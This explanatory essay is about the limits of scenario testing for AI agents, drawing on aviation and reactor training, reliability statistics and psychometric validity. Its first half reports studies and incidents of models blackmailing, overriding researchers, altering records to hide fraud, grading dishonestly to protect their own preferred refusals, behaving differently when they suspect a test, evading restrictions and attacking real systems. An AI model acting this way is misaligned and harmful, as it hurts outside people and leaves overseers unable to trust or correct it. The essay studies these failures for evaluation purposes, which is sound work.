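To produce this result, the advice had to contain good examples of someone thinking a problem through, not just plausible answers on the right topic. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, not much better than with no extra training.

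### A better score, with little change elsewhere

The more important comparison used a held-out measure, Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. It covers a much wider range of misbehaviour than the three dilemmas, and the test-like training data did not imitate it. Kutasov and colleagues found that practising on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on this assessment. Of the models they compared on an older version, the one trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour.

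Training a model on scenarios that resemble the test can leave a developer worse off. A misconduct rate of 22 per cent is a warning that something is wrong with the model. If the training lowers the rate to 1 per cent without fixing the wider problem, the developer no longer has that warning. Airlines were in a similar position when their pilots flew announced stalls perfectly, because this did not show whether the pilots could handle unexpected ones.

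Kutasov and colleagues think this kind of training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards, because the test then covers more or less the whole problem. But hardly anyone is worried about the exact situation in a test of blackmail in a fictional office, so that test is useful only as a sign of what the model might do in other situations.

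Anthropic has released a model trained each way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training instead, scored zero on the same family of tests. But in situations very different from the ones Sonnet 4.5 trained on, it misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5.

This comparison of two released models is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had also changed its training data, practice environments and rewards by the time it made Opus 4.5. Any of those changes could have helped. But the comparison does show that two models with the same test score can behave quite differently elsewhere.

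### What did carry over

These experiments can be read as strong evidence that training transfers to a different kind of task. A model that had practised giving advice in conversations behaved better when it had tools, a goal and something to lose. Evidence-based training for pilots relies on this kind of transfer but has struggled to demonstrate it.

Training that resembled the test less closely also reduced blackmail. The team had Claude write stories about AIs that behave well, and documents discussing the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The stories were not aimed at blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of this material reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. In experiments on a smaller model, the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.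 The models that could recall the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, which suggests they had done more than memorise it.

Variety in the training data helped even when it seemed irrelevant. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations. Although the model never needed the tools, misconduct in the three dilemmas fell somewhat faster during training than it did with plain conversations.

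These results call for caution because the people training the models knew the dilemmas, even though the models had not seen them. The team described the worrying behaviour to the model that generated the advice data, and compared many versions of its datasets by the trained models' scores on the three dilemmas. The best of many versions is likely to look a little better than it is. By contrast, the people who train reactor operators may not see the test scenarios. The good result on the broader assessment partly addresses this concern, though Anthropic designed that assessment too.

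Training that doesn't resemble the test can also do harm. In a study released in November 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere taught a model to cheat on coding exercises. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, the model then lied about its goals and tried to undermine the researchers' work to stop the cheating. Learning to cheat at programming thus changed its behaviour well beyond the exercises, whereas 10,000 examples of good conduct barely changed another model's behaviour outside the test. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, so it is hard to predict which lessons will affect a model's behaviour more widely.

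### New scenarios in the summer of 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for new failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An AI auditor played the people in a simulated workplace while the tested model did its job. The team ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another model, GPT-5.5, classified the outcomes from the transcripts.

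In one scenario, the model objects to an experiment that its research team has decided to run. In another, its user is hiding financial misconduct from investors. In the third, it believes its company is misreporting a safety result. The table shows the number of runs out of 20 in which some of the models misbehaved.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Did so secretly | Altered records to hide misconduct | Leaked confidential information |
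|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

A good result in one scenario does not reliably predict a good result in another. Grok 4.3 seldom interfered with the experiment but almost always altered the records. This might be because it is very compliant, since the first scenario tempts a model to disobey and the second tempts it to obey when it should refuse. A test for disobedience alone would have ranked Grok among the safer models.

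The Claude Opus 4.5 results are the most direct evidence of how well the earlier training carried over, because that model had a perfect score on the older dilemmas. It still overrode its research team in 8 of 20 runs, though it told them each time. In a separate run of the leak scenario, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and encouragement, then helped her word a message that disclosed the problem outside the company. (The table leaves out this disclosure because a human sent the message.) The training had carried over to only some new situations.

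But these figures don't show how often the models ordinarily misbehave, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures. They adjusted each scenario until it produced interesting behaviour in particular models, including Opus 4.5 in both the experiment and the fraud scenarios. A model from another company might have a low rate only because nobody had looked as hard for its weaknesses.

The samples are also small. For each rate, the team calculated a Wilson interval, a range of true rates that fit the observed result. With no failures in 20 runs, the 95 per cent interval still reaches

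3.84 ÷ (20 + 3.84) ≈ 16%

A model that never misbehaved in the test could therefore still misbehave in about one in six runs. For 13 failures in 20 runs, the interval is 43 to 82 per cent. Twenty runs are enough to show that a failure recurs, but too few to rank the models with any confidence.

Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the leak simulation did not reliably predict what Claude would do in a real workplace. That is a fair criticism, since the scenarios don't measure how often the pressures they simulate arise in practice. But they show that certain failures are possible under those pressures, and a developer can use them to look for similar problems in real deployments.

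### Models as examiners

Much of this work relies on language models for grading because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Lynch and colleagues tested whether models grade honestly. They took 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked other models to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", where the correct label was always "non-compliant".

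The graders' labels depended on how the prompt said developers would use them. When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that developers would use "compliant" transcripts for this instead, the model's error rate was 3 per cent. In some of its written reasoning, a Claude grader acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect behaviour it approved of.

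Models from other developers were much less affected. GPT-5.5, which graded the workplace scenarios, made errors in 11 per cent of cases. But the researchers had picked refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as important, and other graders may make more errors on different subjects. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Opus 4.8's errors to below 10 per cent, though several other Claude models then often declined to give a label.

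Airlines can catch a biased instructor by comparing several instructors' grades. Comparing grades from several copies of one model would not work as well, because the copies are likely to share the same bias.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Pilots always know when they are in a simulator, but examiners often can't tell whether a language model has recognised a test. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

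Researchers can get round this by finding the patterns of internal activity that represent being tested, suppressing them and running the test again. Lynch and colleagues report that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario from zero to about 7 per cent, so part of its perfect score seems to have depended on recognising the test. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, which could well have made such tests easier for it to spot, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

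Seven per cent is still a low rate, and suppressing internal activity may affect other things besides the intended idea. The result is evidence that the effect exists, but probably not a precise measure of its size.

Anthropic reached a similar view of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the news site Upstox, Anthropic said in a risk report from early 2026 that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour. The model generally became more compliant. Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, because it also had evidence from the model's internal activity and its behaviour in trial deployments.

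Suspicion of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. In the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to support a conclusion. A model may behave worse when it treats the scenario as unreal, or the suspicion may have had no effect.

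### Taking the real world for a test

A model that mistakes a real situation for an exercise can do more damage than one that makes the opposite mistake, because it may do things that it would avoid if it thought real people were affected. In 2026, several Claude models caused harm outside their tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, has the most relevant title but is of limited help. It describes four kinds of behaviour: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round a restriction to reach data, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).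 Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal.

According to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for software developers, Anthropic attributed most of these cases to persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. This is a different fault from confusion, because a model can evade a restriction on a website whether or not it thinks the website is real. Anthropic also thought clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some cases, and it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its safeguards.

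Much better evidence on confusion had come a month earlier, when Anthropic assessed four incidents from cybersecurity tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In each incident, a Claude model broke into outside organisations' computer systems.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers showed the evidence Mythos 5 had seen during the run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions.

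The model could tell the difference but mostly didn't, and it is debatable whether "confusion" is the right word. The researchers reran part of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. With or without the stronger signs, it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs. It abandoned that route in every run only when a message stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

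Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks that was too generous, and that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless about the possible harm. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

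Instructions helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Briefing an agent at the start of a job lasting many hours is therefore unlikely to help much.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble with a test that was connected on purpose, so the wrong configuration can't explain everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off in both sets of tests.

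Anthropic had seen no warning of misconduct this severe in its pre-release tests, none of which combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test, along with others based on the incidents. When it recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Broader training may have helped, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate held-out test.

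The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this case, so the result does not show what they would have done on the real internet.

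## What passed scenarios show about rare events

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not recreate the conditions in which Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. But even when a test is realistic and the model can't recognise it, twenty runs will seldom reveal a failure that happens once in thousands. A tester can easily calculate how many clean runs are needed to rule out a given failure rate, and the number is usually far more than anyone has done.

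### The arithmetic of a clean record

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails one run in ten has a 73 per cent chance of three clean runs but only a 4 per cent chance of thirty. After thirty clean runs, a tester can therefore reasonably rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent.

By convention, luck is unusual if it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record:

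p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Project Bluebird's examination for air traffic control agents has three runs, so the first row is the most that a flawless performance in it could show. (Lynch and colleagues' figure for 20 clean runs was 16 per cent, because their formula has a slightly wider margin.)

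An agent can fail a run and still pass the test, but each failure increases the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, calculates how many runs it takes to show, at 90 per cent confidence, that an agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time. It takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten. Testers have to choose the number of runs beforehand, because if they keep adding runs until the agent passes, they will pass some agents that fail too often.

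Recent proposals for testing business agents use much smaller numbers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) calls for three to five trials of each case, all of them successful. An agent that gets a case wrong one time in five will pass three trials about half the time. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 50 reruns without a failure for high-risk scenarios, such as those involving personal data, but an agent that passes them all could still have a failure rate of almost 6 per cent. These rules are useful for catching plainly unreliable agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) sensibly adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there is too little evidence. In its worked example, 50 trials can't establish that an agent meets a required pass rate of 85 per cent, because the true rate could be as low as 79 per cent.

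### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats each run as a new random draw from the situations the agent will meet in use. Repeating one scenario a hundred times doesn't meet this condition. It only measures the failure rate for that scenario, and the rate can be very different for a similar one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

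Scenarios written by examiners are not a random sample of ordinary work either. Most are deliberately harder, so an agent's failure rate in the test may be well above its rate in use. It may also be lower, if the examiners have missed something. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

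The system also has to stay the same. Correcting a fault creates a new system, and the correction may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini could see no way to become confident that it had not except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. Strictly, then, every update to a model resets the count of clean runs to zero, unless the developer has another reason to believe the old results still apply.

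### A million years of testing

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models. In the early 1990s, aircraft makers were starting to rely on software for critical functions, and regulators wanted catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait 114 years.

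Developers hoped to shorten the test by tracking how a program improved as they removed bugs, then extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military command system, where running the program nearly twelve times as long improved its reliability less than fourfold.

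Few AI agents need to be that reliable, and simulation has become cheap. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. They added that the doubt then moves to whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. If an automated judge overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 6 ÷ n. If the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal that kind.

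They also complained that people cited their paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can demonstrate. They had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

### Situations that no scenario represents

In practice, testers sort situations into classes and write scenarios for each. Let f₁ be the share of real use that falls into the first class and p₁ the failure rate within it, and so on for the other classes. Some situations belong to no class. Let u be their share and r the failure rate in them. Then

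P(failure) = (f₁ × p₁) + (f₂ × p₂) + … + (u × r)

Coverage is the share of situations in use that the scenarios represent, weighted by how often they arise, so it equals 1 − u.

Take an invented agent that approves payments for a company:

| Situation | Share of payments | Failure rate | Failures per million payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| Unusual but legitimate request | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |
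| Familiar type of fraud | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Anything no scenario represents | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 200 |
| Total | 100% | | 227 |

Coverage is 99.9 per cent, but the uncovered 0.1 per cent produces almost nine-tenths of the failures. More runs would only measure the first three rows more precisely. If the developers removed every fault they could find in those rows, the number of failures would fall from 227 to 200. Halving the uncovered share would prevent about 100 failures.

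The 1 in 5 figure has to be a guess because no scenario tests it. A cautious analyst could assume that the agent always fails in a situation nobody foresaw, which would make the last row 1,000.

The uncovered share is easier to estimate. Someone could take real payments in the order they arrived and check whether each belongs to a class. If 3,000 in a row do, the zero-failure bound puts u below 0.1 per cent. But the estimate relies on the checker noticing when a payment is new in a way that matters, and fraudsters change their methods.

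When the classes are known but the tests are spread unevenly among them, a simpler remedy is to reweight existing results by how often each class occurs in use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. This corrects the f terms in the formula, but the last term has no results to reweight.

### A 95 per cent pass mark for business agents

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a "Trust Certificate" for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. A language model writes test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, and a language model judges the results. Claude Sonnet 4 did both in the main experiment, and Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that it may have favoured its own work. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios is "Approved" and can be deployed. One that passes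 between 80 and 95 per cent is "Conditional" and needs a person's permission, and one that passes fewer is "Rejected".

The test suites in the pilot study had 30 scenarios each, so an agent could fail one and still score above 95 per cent. An agent with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would score that well nearly one time in five. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real work, 29 passes out of 30 would show only that the failure rate was below about 15 per cent.

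Test scenarios are deliberately not a representative sample of an agent's work, since many are attacks or borderline cases. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed on the job. It also gives every scenario equal weight, even though the one failure might be a breach of sanctions law. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) handles this better by keeping its measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin.

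Coverage is the larger problem. Tuan and Sanyal checked the scenarios against 125 legal requirements, and the suites written with their method covered 48.3 per cent on average. A common alternative, in which the model invents scenarios around typical users, covered 33.1 per cent, but their design calls for 95 per cent. They also planted 25 faults in agents, and in the main experiment their suites caught 40 per cent of them. Both tests included only rules and faults that somebody had already listed. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that a rule missing from the description creates a systematic blind spot.

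The method can still find real faults. A Vietnamese bank ran an agent to screen new customers without yet putting its decisions into effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then identified the cause, a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The certificate also lapses whenever the agent's code or model changes, which is consistent with the assumption that the system stays the same.

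The threshold of 95 is weakly supported. Tuan and Sanyal call their thresholds illustrative and have not calibrated them against incidents in use, and no agent in the pilot reached the upper one. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The evidence falls far short of showing that a bank could safely leave an "Approved" agent alone.

### Making failures more common

The Driving Intelligence Test at Mcity makes other drivers more dangerous so that each run yields more information, then corrects the results for the added danger. Feng, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something hazardous, such as cutting in. Nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and useless for training the network, so they discarded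 those moments, more than 99 per cent of the data, and trained it on the rest.

In a simulation of a two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within about 30 per cent would have taken 190 million tests in ordinary traffic. In the altered traffic it took about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car around the Mcity track among simulated vehicles, and reached the same precision with 117 tests.

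Faster testing of this kind doesn't help with the uncovered term, because the car still meets only what the simulation contains. The altered traffic must also be able to produce every kind of crash that ordinary traffic could. If it makes one kind impossible, the estimate will be too low, and the results won't show the error. Liu and Feng (2024) add in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the method can become very inefficient in complicated scenes, because the estimates vary too much between sets of runs.

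Angell and colleagues have adapted the idea to language models. When they sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid collecting so many, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results to recover the original model's rate. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applies to one wording of one request, and they sampled single responses rather than jobs of many steps, in which an early mistake can affect every later step.

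### Searching and extrapolating

Another approach is to look for failures directly, as Lynch and colleagues did when they adjusted workplace scenarios until models misbehaved. Finding a failure proves that it can happen and lets the developer fix it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* proposes turning each failure in real use into a permanent test case, so that coverage grows a little each time. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong place. Searches can also turn up behaviour too rare ever to matter, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

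Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting failures that have not yet happened. A model that refuses a dangerous request when asked once may still have a small probability of complying. The researchers measured this probability for every request in a test set and tracked how the highest value grew with the number of requests. On a suitable scale the growth is close to a straight line, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it.

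Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will get a harmful answer 1 time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will do so 1 time in 10. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

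In tests with dangerous chemical and biological questions, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86 per cent of cases. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin if the forecast is used to decide whether to release a model. They also forecast power-seeking choices, but only in multiple-choice questions.

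The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test set. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the source changes, and they note that people trying to misuse a model will change their requests in response to its answers. The method can therefore warn about rare failures only in the kinds of use a developer already has data on.

### Adding what is already known

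Testers almost always know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that earlier evidence with test results. The analyst begins with a "prior", a set of probabilities for how reliable the system might be, and updates it after each run.

Littlewood and Strigini showed how little testing adds when the prior is empty. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

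t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. After a 1,000-hour test, an analyst could be confident of a million failure-free hours only if they were essentially confident of that before the test.

Such a belief needs its own evidence, some of which engineers can get from similar products or by changing a trusted design only slightly. A good track record is weaker evidence than it seems. If all ten of a developer's previous systems met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

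*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what a cautious person can conclude from an expert's belief. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs. That leaves a 1 per cent chance that the expert is wrong, in which case the system might fail every time. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next run is therefore about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the expert, so claiming a lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely change it.

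### The numbers behind a human licence

No pilot has ever met these standards. A captain who correctly handles an engine failure in the simulator twice a year for 30 years has 60 successful runs, which put the failure rate below 5 per cent. The newest airliners have about one fatal accident per 10 million flights, and a single crew would need 30 million flights without a fatal accident to demonstrate a rate that low. Researchers calculate error rates for reactor operators by pooling results from many crews, so the figures describe operators in general and not the person applying for a licence.

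Examiners can reasonably demand 30,000 runs from an agent and only a handful from a trainee controller if they know less about the agent beforehand. A short driving test is weak evidence on its own. But Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, and the examiner can draw on the record of generations of drivers. Most of them passed a similar test and then coped with ice, diversions and loose dogs that the test never included. In Bayesian terms, the examiner starts with a strong prior that the candidate will cope too, and the test only has to show that this person isn't an exception. An examiner who wants to license an agent after an equally short test needs a comparable reason to expect it to cope with what the test left out.

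## Why a pass may say less about a learned system than about a person

An examiner's reason for expecting a candidate to cope with untested situations usually goes unstated. For someone applying to drive a car or supervise a reactor, the full argument would run:

1. The candidate handled the situations in the check.
2. Candidates of this kind who handle those situations usually handle the ones left out.
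3. So this candidate will probably handle the ones left out.

The check provides evidence only for line 1. Line 2 describes a whole population of candidates, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Line 2 could be true of people but false of learned systems. If so, a person and a machine with the same marks would deserve different amounts of trust.

### What examiners take for granted about people

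Human candidates have much in common before training starts. They grew up in the same physical world with much the same senses. They know that fuel runs out, that warning lights can be faulty, and that a colleague who has stopped answering may need help. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) say in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that common-sense assumptions of this sort, which come from evolution, experience or both, let people learn from a few examples. Pilots also have a personal interest in flying safely, because they are on board. Regulators can draw on the long record of earlier licence-holders.

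These shared foundations make it possible to judge someone's competence quickly, without a track record. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that people can do this by probing for understanding. They can ask for an explanation of the principle, pose a "what if", or set an especially hard case.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a few questions are enough to test a person's understanding of a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example exposes the mistake.

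In their notation, f* is the correct interpretation of a concept, F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold, and F_l is the set that language models hold. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if

for every f in F_h: if f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*

Nobody with a human misunderstanding can answer every question in S correctly. But the guarantee covers only F_h, so a model with some other misunderstanding might answer every question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages.

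They conclude that a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. That is slightly too strong, because the test would also work if models had very different misunderstandings, provided each one led to a wrong answer somewhere in the test. But test writers choose questions to catch human mistakes, so they would catch other kinds only by luck.

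The reactor examination at Millstone relies on a similar assumption. A human supervisor who cuts the water supply to the steam generators at the right step almost certainly knows that the water carries heat away, so the examiner needn't ask. An agent might reach the same step by matching the words in the procedure to the alarms. Both would pass, but only the supervisor would have much understanding of the plant to work from if the procedure didn't fit the situation.

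### Models that could define a concept but not use it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models have such gaps. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2 per cent correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use the concept.

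| Task | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 |
| Edit | Supply the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rate on the classification task, where guessing would be right half the time, so that a score of 1 is equivalent to guessing. A score of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 28 per cent of the examples wrong. The other two figures are ordinary failure rates. Results varied between models, and on the generation task they ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL.

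In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it didn't. It is hard to think of a misunderstanding that would lead a person to give all three answers.

An examiner would naturally respond by asking more questions. The researchers simulated this by requiring a model to define the concept and answer several classification questions correctly, then checking whether it could answer ten more. The longer test was only modestly better at identifying models that could use the concept.

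The models' inconsistency may help to explain this. The researchers had each model produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two the result was. Across nine models, the second answer contradicted the first about 11 per cent of the time. The rate was about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. A person who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern will make the same mistake every time, but a test can easily miss a mistake that a model makes only some of the time.

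But this kind of consistency wasn't enough. In a further test, after correctly answering a question about a concept, the models wrote new questions about it and answered them, making some answers slightly wrong on request. They then graded the answers. About 31 per cent of the grades were wrong, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average.

The researchers did not give the same tasks to people, which is a serious gap in the experiment. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways. That is convincing for rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Definitions are also easy to recite, both for students and for models trained on thousands of textbooks. The results therefore count most heavily against written and oral examinations, and less against simulator checks, where the candidate has to act.

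### The same mark with a different meaning

Psychologists have a name for what line 2 requires. A test has "measurement invariance" between two groups if candidates with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this to AI and argue that developers should stop giving models human tests and build new ones. They describe a candidate's score on one item of a test as

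score = α + (λ × trait) + noise

Here α is a baseline and λ measures how strongly the item reflects the trait. Psychologists estimate both from large samples of people. If λ is large for people but close to zero for language models, an examiner can learn something about a person from the item but almost nothing about a model.

Personality questionnaires that work on people can fail on models. A typical questionnaire contains statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural values, reports a study by Meyer and others of 56 models and 29 human questionnaires. People's scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated, as they should be, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models' scores were positively correlated, between +0.61 and +0.81, because a model that agreed with a statement tended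 to agree with its opposite too. Such response habits accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 81 to 90 per cent in models'.

A model like this can still score like a person. If it gives 4 out of 5 to both statements, the marker reverses the second to a 2, and the average is 3. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, average scores on the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the model had an ordinary personality.

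Internal consistency can also be a misleading sign of quality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models' answers looked internally consistent by the usual statistic but did not group into the five traits the questionnaire was supposed to measure.

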